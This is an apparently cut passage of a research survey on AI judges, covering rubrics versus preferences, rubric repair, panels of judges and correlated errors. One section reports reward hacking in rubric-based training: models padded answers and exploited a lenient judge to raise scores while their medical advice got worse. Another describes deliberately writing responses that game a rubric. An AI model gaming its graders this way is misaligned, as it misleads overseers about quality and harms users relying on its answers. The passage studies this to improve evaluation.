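The excellent outputs earned more points but lost even more to penalties for things like irrelevant material. Without the penalties, GPT-5.4 ranked the excellent output above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing them raised the lawyers' figure only from 57% to 63%, so GPT-5.4 probably applied the penalties differently from the lawyers, for whom they were written.

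All eight model judges that Yang and colleagues tested did better with preferences than with rubric scores. The gap was especially large for Claude Opus 4.8, which matched the intended order in 89.0% of comparisons but only 46.5% of pairs of rubric scores. Its preferences seem much better than the lawyers', but a judge that always chose the longer output would have beaten every lawyer and every model, because the output from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of the pairs the lawyers compared.

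### How much of the difference is length

Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to return so they could test how length affects people's choices. They kept each excellent output and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new, longer output of good or intermediate quality to compare it with. Across 300 comparisons, the lawyers chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

The researchers split the original preference into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that comes from everything else. If reversing the lengths reverses L and leaves Q unchanged, then

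0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two thirds of the lawyers' preference for excellent outputs was associated with length. At equal lengths, they would have chosen the excellent output about 57% of the time. That is close to the 54.2% for rubrics, but the two figures cover different sets of comparisons, and length may also have affected the rubric scores.

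This weakens the claim that the lawyers' preferences reflected subtle qualities that the rubrics missed. It doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased, because a longer memo can cover more exceptions and explain the reasoning better, and the new outputs may have improved as they got longer.

The intended order of the outputs may also not match their true quality, because asking a model for "excellent" work doesn't necessarily produce better legal advice. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the variation was realistic, and GPT-5.4 ranked excellent outputs above good ones in 69 of 100 trials, but neither check shows which memo would serve a client better. If the levels differed mainly in depth and length and had much the same legal content, their similar rubric scores may have been right.

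The prompts also raised or lowered all six dimensions together, whereas a real memo may be deep but imprecise. In a further test that mixed levels across the dimensions, GPT-5.4 still did better with preferences (58% of pairs against 45%), but that test involved no lawyers.

The result also depends on one set of rubrics. The researchers checked 84 criteria from five of these rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six dimensions, but most of the matching criteria were about completeness. Better rubrics might give more weight to judgment and nuance. Some of the rubrics' weakness was fixable, since Han and Kim (2026) report in *Agreement Without Alignment* that a method called CalibratedRubric brought scores on these tasks closer to the human labels by dropping criteria that judges could not apply consistently.

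Preferences also have the practical disadvantage of not recording reasons that an evaluator can reuse. If a lawyer only picks one memo over another, a developer can't tell what to fix and a client can't tell whether either memo is safe to follow. They can learn this from a failed criterion, if the criterion is good. The experiment supports using preferences to rank legal work, but it gives no reason to discard rubrics for finding particular faults.

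### Clearer rubrics and human agreement

An obvious remedy for rubrics that miss what experts value is to write them more clearly. Disagreement between judges seems to show where a rubric is unclear, and finding it takes no expert time. Han and Kim tested this approach in October 2026 with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The researchers split each rubric into smaller criteria and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those criteria, sometimes adding examples of responses that passed and failed. It had the judges' explanations but no human grades. As a control, the researchers had Claude rewrite an equal number of the other criteria in the same way.

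On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the judges' agreement with each other rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the control, agreement was almost unchanged, at 0.572, so choosing the disputed criteria mattered. But the rank correlation between the judges' combined scores and the experts' ratings went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change well within chance.

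An ambiguous criterion can lead a panel's majority to disagree with human raters even when everyone applies their own reading of it without mistakes. Suppose a rubric asks whether a summary is "relevant". Three judges take this to mean that it includes the main points, while the other two judges and the human raters take it to mean that it includes nothing unnecessary. If the two meanings give opposite verdicts on 40% of summaries, the majority will disagree with the human raters on that 40%.

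| Wording of the criterion | Average agreement between judges | Average agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 76% | 76% |
| Rewritten as "includes the main points" | 100% | 60% |
| Rewritten as "includes nothing unnecessary" | 100% | 100% |

Either rewrite makes the judges agree completely with each other, but only one makes them agree more with people. An editor that sees no human grades cannot tell which. If it chooses the right meaning for half of the ambiguous criteria, agreement with people averages 80%, barely higher than before. Han and Kim explain their result the same way. They recommend using disagreement between judges to find unclear criteria, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

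The method had no clear effect on the other two datasets, HealthBench and a set of chat conversations. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria covered only 15% of the items, so a large effect was unlikely. On all three datasets, rewriting the disputed criteria left the judges' judgments slightly further from people's than rewriting other criteria did, although each difference could be due to chance. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have made it easier for them to agree on the new wording. None of the datasets contained long professional analyses.

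Some criteria are worded confusingly even though their correct meaning is clear. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a response does *not* ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded a response made up entirely of questions. It correctly explained that the response failed the criterion, then marked the criterion as met. Wording the criterion positively might have avoided the mistake, and would not have required an expert to interpret it.

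### Examples, added detail and human preferences

The wording of a criterion also depends on who writes it. For *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people write all 2,593 criteria, because someone who only reviews a model's draft may accept too much of it. The criteria cover 101 requests for long research reports, on topics from business planning to history. One person wrote a request and its rubric, a second suggested changes until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result. The researchers call these people experts, though they were not specialists in each subject. They had strong scientific or technical backgrounds and chose topics they knew.

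The rubrics distinguish mandatory criteria, worth 4 or 5 points in either direction, from optional ones worth up to 3. Readers can therefore see which failures are serious. But if the judge adds up the points, a response can make up for missing a mandatory 5-point criterion by meeting two optional ones worth 3 and 2.

According to Han and Kim's summary of the experiments in *ResearchRubrics*, criteria worked better with concrete examples and worse when a model expanded them. An example can show how strictly to apply a criterion, as the marked responses in XpertBench were meant to do. A model's expansion may also add detail, but the criterion's author may not have meant to require all of it.

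Han and Kim's own results fit this explanation. When they had a model rewrite whole rubrics without adding anything new, agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on every dataset. Rewording may matter less than authors expect, since GPT-5.2 Pro's grades in *QEDBench* also correlated almost equally with the experts' grades under two quite different rubrics.

Human preferences offer another way to repair a rubric. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) worked with general rubrics that apply to many prompts. A model read 1,000 pairs of responses from each of four datasets and proposed criteria that might explain which response the raters had preferred. The raters were people in three of the datasets and an AI model in the fourth, UltraFeedback. Some criteria separated the responses without predicting which one the raters preferred. For example, the two responses often differ in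 length, but the longer one may be preferred only half the time.

The researchers therefore kept only criteria on which the preferred response usually scored higher. This raised the average accuracy of three judges on new pairs slightly, from 65.0% to 68.6%, but an existing method called Auto-Rubric had already reached 68.7%. The smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, was less accurate with the filtered rubrics than with no rubric.

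A second repair made the criteria harder to exploit. A vague criterion such as "helpful, factual, and clear" might lead a judge to reward a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30. Roy and colleagues had one model write responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model graded the responses, and a third, which didn't see the grades, checked whether they really violated that purpose. At first, 46.4% of the attempts succeeded. The researchers then rewrote the criteria, for instance by listing things not to reward or capping the score for certain failures, and the success rate fell to 36.0%. Agreement between judges hardly changed, falling from 0.531 to 0.519.

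Agreement between judges was a poor predictor of how easily a rubric could be exploited. The researchers compared six methods of writing rubrics. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement (0.319) but also the lowest rate of successful attacks (30%). Inverse CAI had much higher agreement (0.558), but 52% of attacks on it succeeded. The attack success rates are approximate because people confirmed only about 73% of the violations that the checking model reported.

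Unlike Han and Kim's editor, these repairs use evidence of what people want, but faults in that evidence can carry over to the rubric. If people prefer longer answers for poor reasons, as the lawyers may have, a rubric repaired to match their choices can favor length too.

### Training a model to score well

Developers also use rubrics in reinforcement learning. A model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them with a rubric, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This is a severe test of the rubric because training reinforces whatever earns points, including shortcuts that don't make the answer better. Because training is designed to raise the score, a higher score doesn't show that the answers have improved.

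Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on medical and scientific questions. In one medical run, the judge was gpt-oss-120b, which agreed with the majority of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of criteria. Those three models then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they weren't.

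On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their points rewarded a response for including something, and only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

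When the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the trained model also exploited the judge's mistakes. By the end of the medical run, all three frontier models rejected 65% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, up from 39% at the start. GPT-4o-mini had often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or made a related point instead of the required one. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore reduced this exploitation but couldn't make up for what the rubric left out.

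*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the weighted sum itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions, then measured its rubric score and its performance on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training. One of these criteria is whether an answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. The researchers then changed how the judge combined the training criteria, but kept their wording the same.

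| How the judge scored answers in training | Rubric score | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately and added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Whole rubric scored at once | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training a model on the sum of the rubric's criteria raised its rubric score but more than halved its score on the physicians' criteria. The trained model wrote answers about four times as long. When told only that a baby had a fever, it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the advice to seek care. Shorter answers did little better, so length alone didn't explain the low score.

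A weighted sum rewards a model for meeting easy criteria without learning to meet harder ones. Suppose a rubric gives one point for correctly deciding whether a patient needs urgent care and one for reminding the patient to drink water, and the model gets the decision right only 10% of the time. Under a sum, always adding the reminder earns one point. If the two criteria instead form a group worth two points, and an answer must meet both to score, the reminder earns only 0.2 points on average (2 × 0.1). The model then gains much more by learning to make the decision correctly.

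The researchers found the same incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Grouping the criteria recovered only part of the loss. The model could still earn points for one group while failing another, and no criterion penalised unnecessary material. Scoring the whole rubric at once worked about as well as grouping, which fits RAND's finding that simple grading with a whole rubric often beats splitting it up. But every trained version in the table still did worse on the physicians' criteria than the original model.

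Training on rubrics can also improve answers. In the same study, it improved creative and practical writing by the researchers' separate measure, and two judges without a rubric agreed. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a system that searches for information and was trained with a rubric based on experts' knowledge. Two judges that never saw the rubric also scored its answers higher than those of a version trained without one.

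*RAR^2* (2026) tries to make the training score more reliable. Its judge, gpt-oss-120b, grades each response several times on each criterion. The method drops a criterion when the differences between responses are probably smaller than the random variation in the judge's verdicts. On HealthBench, the judge's verdicts were unstable on more than 40% of the criteria during training.

When the judge always chose its most likely next word, its verdicts became more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. On tests that included HealthBench and tasks in finance and law, models trained on the filtered criteria outscored models trained on all the criteria by an average of 3.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.7 for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. As in the other training experiments, model judges gave these scores, so the results don't directly show whether experts would find the trained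 models' answers better.

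## Whether several judges are better than one

An evaluator who doesn't trust one judge can ask several and combine their grades. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice to choose judges from different model families, take a majority vote, and treat a unanimous verdict from three judges as high-confidence. The reasoning goes back at least to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often the majority of a jury would be right.

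### Condorcet's argument

Suppose three judges each decide whether a response is correct, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. With nine such judges the figure is 90%, and it approaches 100% as the panel grows. The argument depends on each judge doing better than chance and on the judges' errors being independent.

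If judges do worse than chance, voting makes the result worse. When each judge is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. A judge can be better than chance overall and still be worse than chance on wrong responses. In *QEDBench*, Llama 4 Maverick passed nearly all the valid proofs, but it also passed 74.8% of the flawed ones. If three independent judges each passed flawed proofs at that rate, a majority vote would pass 84% of them.

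Even when both premises hold, a panel can be less accurate than its best member. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 0.9 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.1 × 0.7², or about 87% of the time. This is because the two weaker judges outvote the best judge more often when the best judge is right than when it is wrong.

### What shared errors do to a majority

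Model judges can make the same errors because their developers train them on overlapping text, they receive the same prompt, and some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose each judge is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions but only 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those depend on a fact that none of the models learned in training. Each judge is then right 70% of the time overall. If their errors were independent across all the questions, a majority of nine would be right about 90% of the time. Here it is right only about 80% of the time, because it is nearly always right on the easier questions and nearly always wrong on the others. Adding more judges can't raise its accuracy above 80%.

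Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, use a formula for the general case. The chance that a judge is right, q, varies from question to question around an average of p, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' errors:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is high, q is usually close to 0 or 1, so the judges tend to be all right or all wrong together. For judges who are right 70% of the time, the formula gives these results:

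| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 90% |
| 0.39 | 72% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 70% | 70% |

A moderate correlation therefore removes most of the benefit of voting, and a very high one removes all of it.

### Repeated runs of one judge

An evaluator can get several grades by running one judge repeatedly or by asking different models. These methods reduce different kinds of error. We can think of a score as a sum:

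score = quality of the response + the judge's general severity + the judge's reaction to this response + chance

Running the same judge again changes only the last term. Using different models also changes the judges' severity and reactions, so those errors can cancel if they go in different directions.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, estimated the size of each source of variation in the scores. Twelve models from four developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B, scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay three times. Differences in severity between judges accounted for a variance of 4,048, their reactions to particular essays and topics for 3,716, and chance variation between runs for 1,877.

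The total is 9,641, so one score from one judge typically differs by about 98 points from the average that judges like these would give. Averaging any number of runs of the same judge reduces the difference only to about 88 points, because that judge's severity and reactions remain. Averaging one run from each of three judges reduces it to about 57 points.

However, the mean score across all twelve judges was 88 points below the human scores, and eleven of the twelve scored the essays lower than the human graders had. A bigger panel would produce a more stable average, but it would still be too low. The human scores are a rough standard because they came from websites that correct practice essays, but all eleven judges that also graded English essays scored those lower than trained raters did.

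The number of runs needed for a stable verdict depends on how close the responses are in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both already old models, compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same pair. It took 11 runs for the majority verdict to match the 50-run majority 95% of the time. The pairs were a hard test because Yagubyan chose responses of nearly equal quality. The order of the two responses also changed between runs, so position bias may explain some of the differences.

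A stable verdict can still be wrong. Yang and colleagues measured how much accuracy repeated votes add on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of responses designed to mislead judges. Errors across repeated runs had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax's M2 models. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. A formula using the measured correlation predicted the accuracy of each of these repeated-vote panels to within two percentage points. When errors were assumed to be independent, the predictions were typically off by about eight points.

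Repeated runs can still be worthwhile for fine-grained scores, where small random differences can change which response ranks first. In ProofBench, for example, the judge that picked the best proofs used the median of five grades.

### The 2024 proposal

Different models seem more likely to make independent errors. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed a panel of models to replace GPT-4, which was then the usual judge but was expensive and tended to favour its own answers. The panel had three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Its verdict was the majority vote when the judges graded answers as right or wrong, and the average when they gave scores.

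The researchers compared the judges with human graders on three sets of factual questions. The table gives Cohen's kappa:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on all three sets, and GPT-4 cost seven to eight times as much. The panel beat its best member by only 0.014 on Natural Questions and 0.004 on TriviaQA, and was slightly behind it on HotpotQA. But the best member varied across the sets, and using the panel meant evaluators didn't have to guess which one to trust.

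GPT-4 did unusually badly on this task, in which judges only had to decide whether a response contained the reference answer they were given. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was reasoning too much and bringing in outside knowledge. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which closed most of the gap.

The panel also reduced self-preference. On one set of multi-step questions, each model's score was most inflated when it judged itself. If one judge in a panel of three overrates a candidate by 6 points and the other two score it accurately, the average overrates it by 2. Averaging helps less if the other judges are related to the candidate. The researchers left mathematics and reasoning, where judges often perform poorly, for later work.

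### Nine judges and about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (May 2026), Kohli measured how independent the judges' errors were in a panel of nine models. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B.

In two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the judges read two short texts and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, a text about a man repairing a bicycle outside a shop leaves open whether the shop sells bicycles. In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, the judges chose which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Each item had been labelled by 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

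Kohli recorded whether each judge was right or wrong on every item and calculated the correlation between the errors of each pair of judges. On MNLI it averaged 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling turns this into an effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

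For n independent judges it would be σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6, so even a hundred judges with the same correlation would be worth fewer than three independent ones. The first five judges already provide nearly two. The formula describes averages, so it is only a guide to how a majority vote will perform, but the votes were disappointing too:

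| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The best judge has an advantage in this comparison, because Kohli identified it from the same labels used to score it. The best judge on SNLI was Claude Sonnet 4.5. On MNLI it was Qwen3-32B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right only 68.3% of the time. An evaluator who used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for both would have done 6.5 points better than the panel on SNLI and 3.7 points worse on MNLI. The panel also did better on MNLI than its average member, which was right 67.5% of the time.

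Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The two OpenAI models' errors had a correlation of 0.437, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.603, the highest of any pair. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points because its vote often reinforced other judges' errors.

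Some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. All nine judges differed from the most common human label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of items with the most human disagreement. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

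Kohli also concludes that item difficulty explains only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on MNLI and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. Kohli measures difficulty by how much people disagreed on an item. A question can be easy for people and hard for every model, so shared difficulty may explain more than 6.8% of the gap.

All these tasks involve very short texts, and the results may not carry over to long analyses. A long argument can go wrong in many places, which gives judges more chances to catch different flaws, but polished writing could mislead all of them at once. Kohli's fourth dataset, RewardBench, is a little closer to long analysis because its items are pairs of model responses. The effective number there was 1.99, and the best judge was right 95.5% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the panel.

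### Weighted votes

It seems sensible to give better judges more weight, and Kohli tried three ways of doing this. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree and disagree, without using the correct labels. The other two methods use correct labels for part of the data. One weights judges by accuracy, and the other also gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with those of the other judges.

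| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy and overlap | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Weighting judges' votes by accuracy made almost no difference, probably because their accuracies were too similar for the weights to change many results. On MNLI, they ranged from about 64% to 72%. Dawid–Skene treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so when several judges share a mistake, it can rate them as more reliable than a judge that avoids it. Allowing for shared errors helped on RewardBench but reduced accuracy on AlphaNLI.

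On SNLI, giving all the weight to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have closed almost half the gap between the simple majority and the prediction for independent errors. Kohli's argument that no weighting scheme can get more out of a panel worth about two votes is therefore too strong, since using only the best judge is itself a weighting scheme. An evaluator would need labelled answers to identify the best judge, but two of the three methods had them.

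### Why the two studies are compatible

Verga and colleagues found in 2024 that a panel beat a large judge, while Kohli found that a panel did no better than its best member. The two studies made different comparisons. Kohli describes Verga and colleagues as comparing their panel with the average judge, but they mainly compared it with GPT-4, which wasn't on the panel and agreed with people less than most of the panel's members did.

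When we compare each panel with its own best member, the results are much closer. The 2024 panel was slightly ahead on two datasets and slightly behind on the third, and Kohli's panel was 0.2 points ahead on MNLI. In these cases the best member was only a little better than some of the others, so including them did little harm. Kohli's panel did clearly worse than its best member on SNLI, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much better than the majority.

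The reference answers may also have helped the 2024 panel. Its judges only had to check answers against the references, and their remaining mistakes may have been careless ones that judges are less likely to share than gaps in knowledge. Neither study tested this.

### The median of three rubric judges

Later in 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested a panel of three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, that graded with rubrics (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*). The models made their main judgments in September on nine sets of human-graded material, including chemistry answers, health advice, learners' essays and chat conversations. The panel's grade was the median of the three models' grades, or the majority answer for yes-or-no criteria.

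The researchers compared the panel with the most accurate of four single judges: the panel's three members and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer but writes no explanation. The panel tied with the best judge on one set of conversations and was behind on the other eight sets, by 12.8 points on the learners' essays, 8.0 on a set of assistant replies and 3.1 or less on the rest. As in Kohli's study, the researchers picked the best judge using the same items they used for the comparison. But Gemini was the best on seven of the nine sets, so its lead is unlikely to be just luck.

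The essay results show how a median can be wrong. Gemini gave the same grade as the human raters 29.9% of the time, and the other two judges did so about 15% of the time. All three usually graded too low. If the raters and Gemini grade an essay's grammar at level 3 and the other two judges grade it at level 2, the median is 2. Taking the median limits the effect of one judge that differs from the rest, but on these essays that judge was often the one that agreed with the human raters.

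The shared instructions may have caused part of this error. The trained raters were used to essays by secondary-school students learning English. The judges read only a short description of each level, such as "some errors in grammar and usage", and graded grammar between one and two levels too low. If so, adding judges won't help, because none of them has been told the standard the raters used. A better rubric or some graded examples might help all of them.

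Language models also mostly repeated the confident errors of Jev, a judge with a different design. Rao and Callison-Burch took 84 wrong answers in which Jev was most confident. The three language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Where several people had rated these items, they had usually disagreed, so some of the answers may have been defensible. The texts were longer than Kohli's, but most were much shorter than a legal opinion or a research report.

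### Requiring every vote

A majority vote does little to correct leniency. Suppose each judge passes 40% of wrong responses and fails 5% of correct ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Wrong responses passed | Correct responses failed |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 40% | 5% |
| Majority of three must pass it | 35% | 0.7% |
| All three must pass it | 6% | 14% |

A majority vote among three judges mainly corrects the rare mistake of failing a good response. Requiring all three judges to pass a response removes most false acceptances but fails more good responses. If the judges make exactly the same mistakes, both rules give the same result as a single judge.

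*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared voting rules for a panel of four judges on 50 responses. All four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians. When two votes were enough to accept a response, the panel wrongly accepted 16, and its kappa with that clinician was 0.30. Requiring all four votes roughly halved the wrong acceptances and raised kappa to 0.56. But Grok alone did almost as well as the full panel, with a kappa of 0.55. With only 50 responses, these figures are very uncertain.

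MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, had the opposite problem, too many false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system of evaluators, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Real failures were rare, and checking the false alarms used up analysts' time. When the team had a second model check 140,000 reported failures, it confirmed 6% of them.

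The team changed the rule so that a response fails only if every run of the same judge fails it. The judge runs up to five times and stops as soon as one run passes the response. Most responses pass on the first run, so the average stays close to one call per response. The team also chose a judge model for each evaluator (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5) and rewrote many of the rubrics to ignore minor or debatable failures.

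On 2,482 artificial test cases, the old system raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real failures. The new system raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real, so the share of correct flags rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the team checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand. The team had also used the same cases to choose the new system's settings.

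Repeated runs account for only part of this improvement. When the team changed only the number of runs, from one to three, flags fell by about 40% on three evaluators. The other 60% appeared in all three runs, so most of these flags weren't due to chance. Five evaluators used only one run in the final system, yet one of them, which checks reading level, went from flagging 11.3% of cases to none.

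The team's records suggest that the new rubrics accounted for most of the improvement. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a response for containing three complimentary phrases, even if it also gave specific corrections. The new one fails a response only when praise takes the place of teaching.

The new system still caught all 570 failures in a separate test set, but the team had written those to be obvious. Nobody knows how many subtler failures it misses. Failing a response only when every run fails it makes the system more lenient, which is reasonable when failures are rare and analysts are busy. For a proof or a legal opinion, where accepting an error is the greater danger, the evaluator would need to accept a response only when every judge passes it.

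### When a panel is worth its cost

A panel makes most sense when the evaluator doesn't know which judge is best. This can happen when there are no expert grades to compare judges with, or when one system has to grade many kinds of work. A weak judge does less harm as one of several than on its own. A panel also makes sense when several small models cost less than one large model, as they did in 2024, or when a single judge would have to grade its own answers.

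If the evaluator has a few hundred expert grades, it is better to measure the judges against them first. Kohli's estimate of the effective number stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, and the same grades show whether one judge is clearly ahead. If one is, adding the other judges' votes may reduce accuracy. At the prices in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, running all three models cost about 29% more than running Gemini alone, and the panel was more accurate than Gemini on only two of the nine sets.

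Large panels are hard to justify. At the correlation between judges that Kohli reports on MNLI, going from three judges to nine triples the number of calls but raises the effective number of judges only from about 1.7 to 2.2. When all the judges lack the same fact, the money would be better spent on a reference answer, which greatly improved grading in the solar cell experiment.

Unanimity is some evidence that a verdict is right. Kohli's nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the items on which they disagreed. But 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts were wrong, whereas only about 0.02% would have been if the judges' errors had been independent.

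That rate comes from one panel on one task, so an evaluator can't assume it will hold for harder work. On the learners' essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, all four single judges were wrong about 64% of the ratings. Model graders of Thai bar exam essays also clustered. Judges that share a mistaken standard may agree with each other most of the time and still be wrong.

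## How much expert grading is still needed

Experts can also disagree about the standard, which makes it unclear what counts as a correct judgment. More grading helps with only some of these disagreements.

### One essay, three marks

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council marked the same 15 essays on partnership and company law. Five exam-takers had each answered three questions. The examiners didn't know that one of the five was Claude Opus 4.6. Each examiner had the question, the official answer and the grading regulation, and didn't see anyone else's marks.

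Three examiners gave one essay 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. The essay correctly concluded that a supplier could demand payment from a company, and it discussed the supplier's good faith. But it didn't cite Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that the official answer treats as decisive. Under the grading regulation, a correct conclusion earns up to 1 point if the reasoning is unusable, 5 to 6 if it is acceptable and 7 to 8 if it is good. The regulation has no rule for an essay that makes the right argument without citing the right section. One examiner thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, while the other two thought the essay had made the argument in substance.

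Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded the essay from the same material and gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All three identified the missing section and rated the reasoning acceptable, a category no examiner had chosen.

Across all 15 essays, the models agreed with each other much more than the examiners did. Agreement was 0.77 among the models and 0.36 among the examiners, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference came almost entirely from the question about good faith. On the ten essays that answered the other two questions, agreement was 0.75 in both groups. With so few essays, the figures are rough, and the examiners' true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

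The researchers also tested 23 more models, for a total of 26. They conclude that 22 of them sided with the two generous examiners on the three essays that left out the section. This count is loose because it includes any model that gave those essays an average of at least 5. The two examiners gave them between 6 and 8, and only 16 models averaged in that range. But no model consistently graded like the strict examiner. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, giving two of the essays 0.5 and 1, but it gave the third 5.5.

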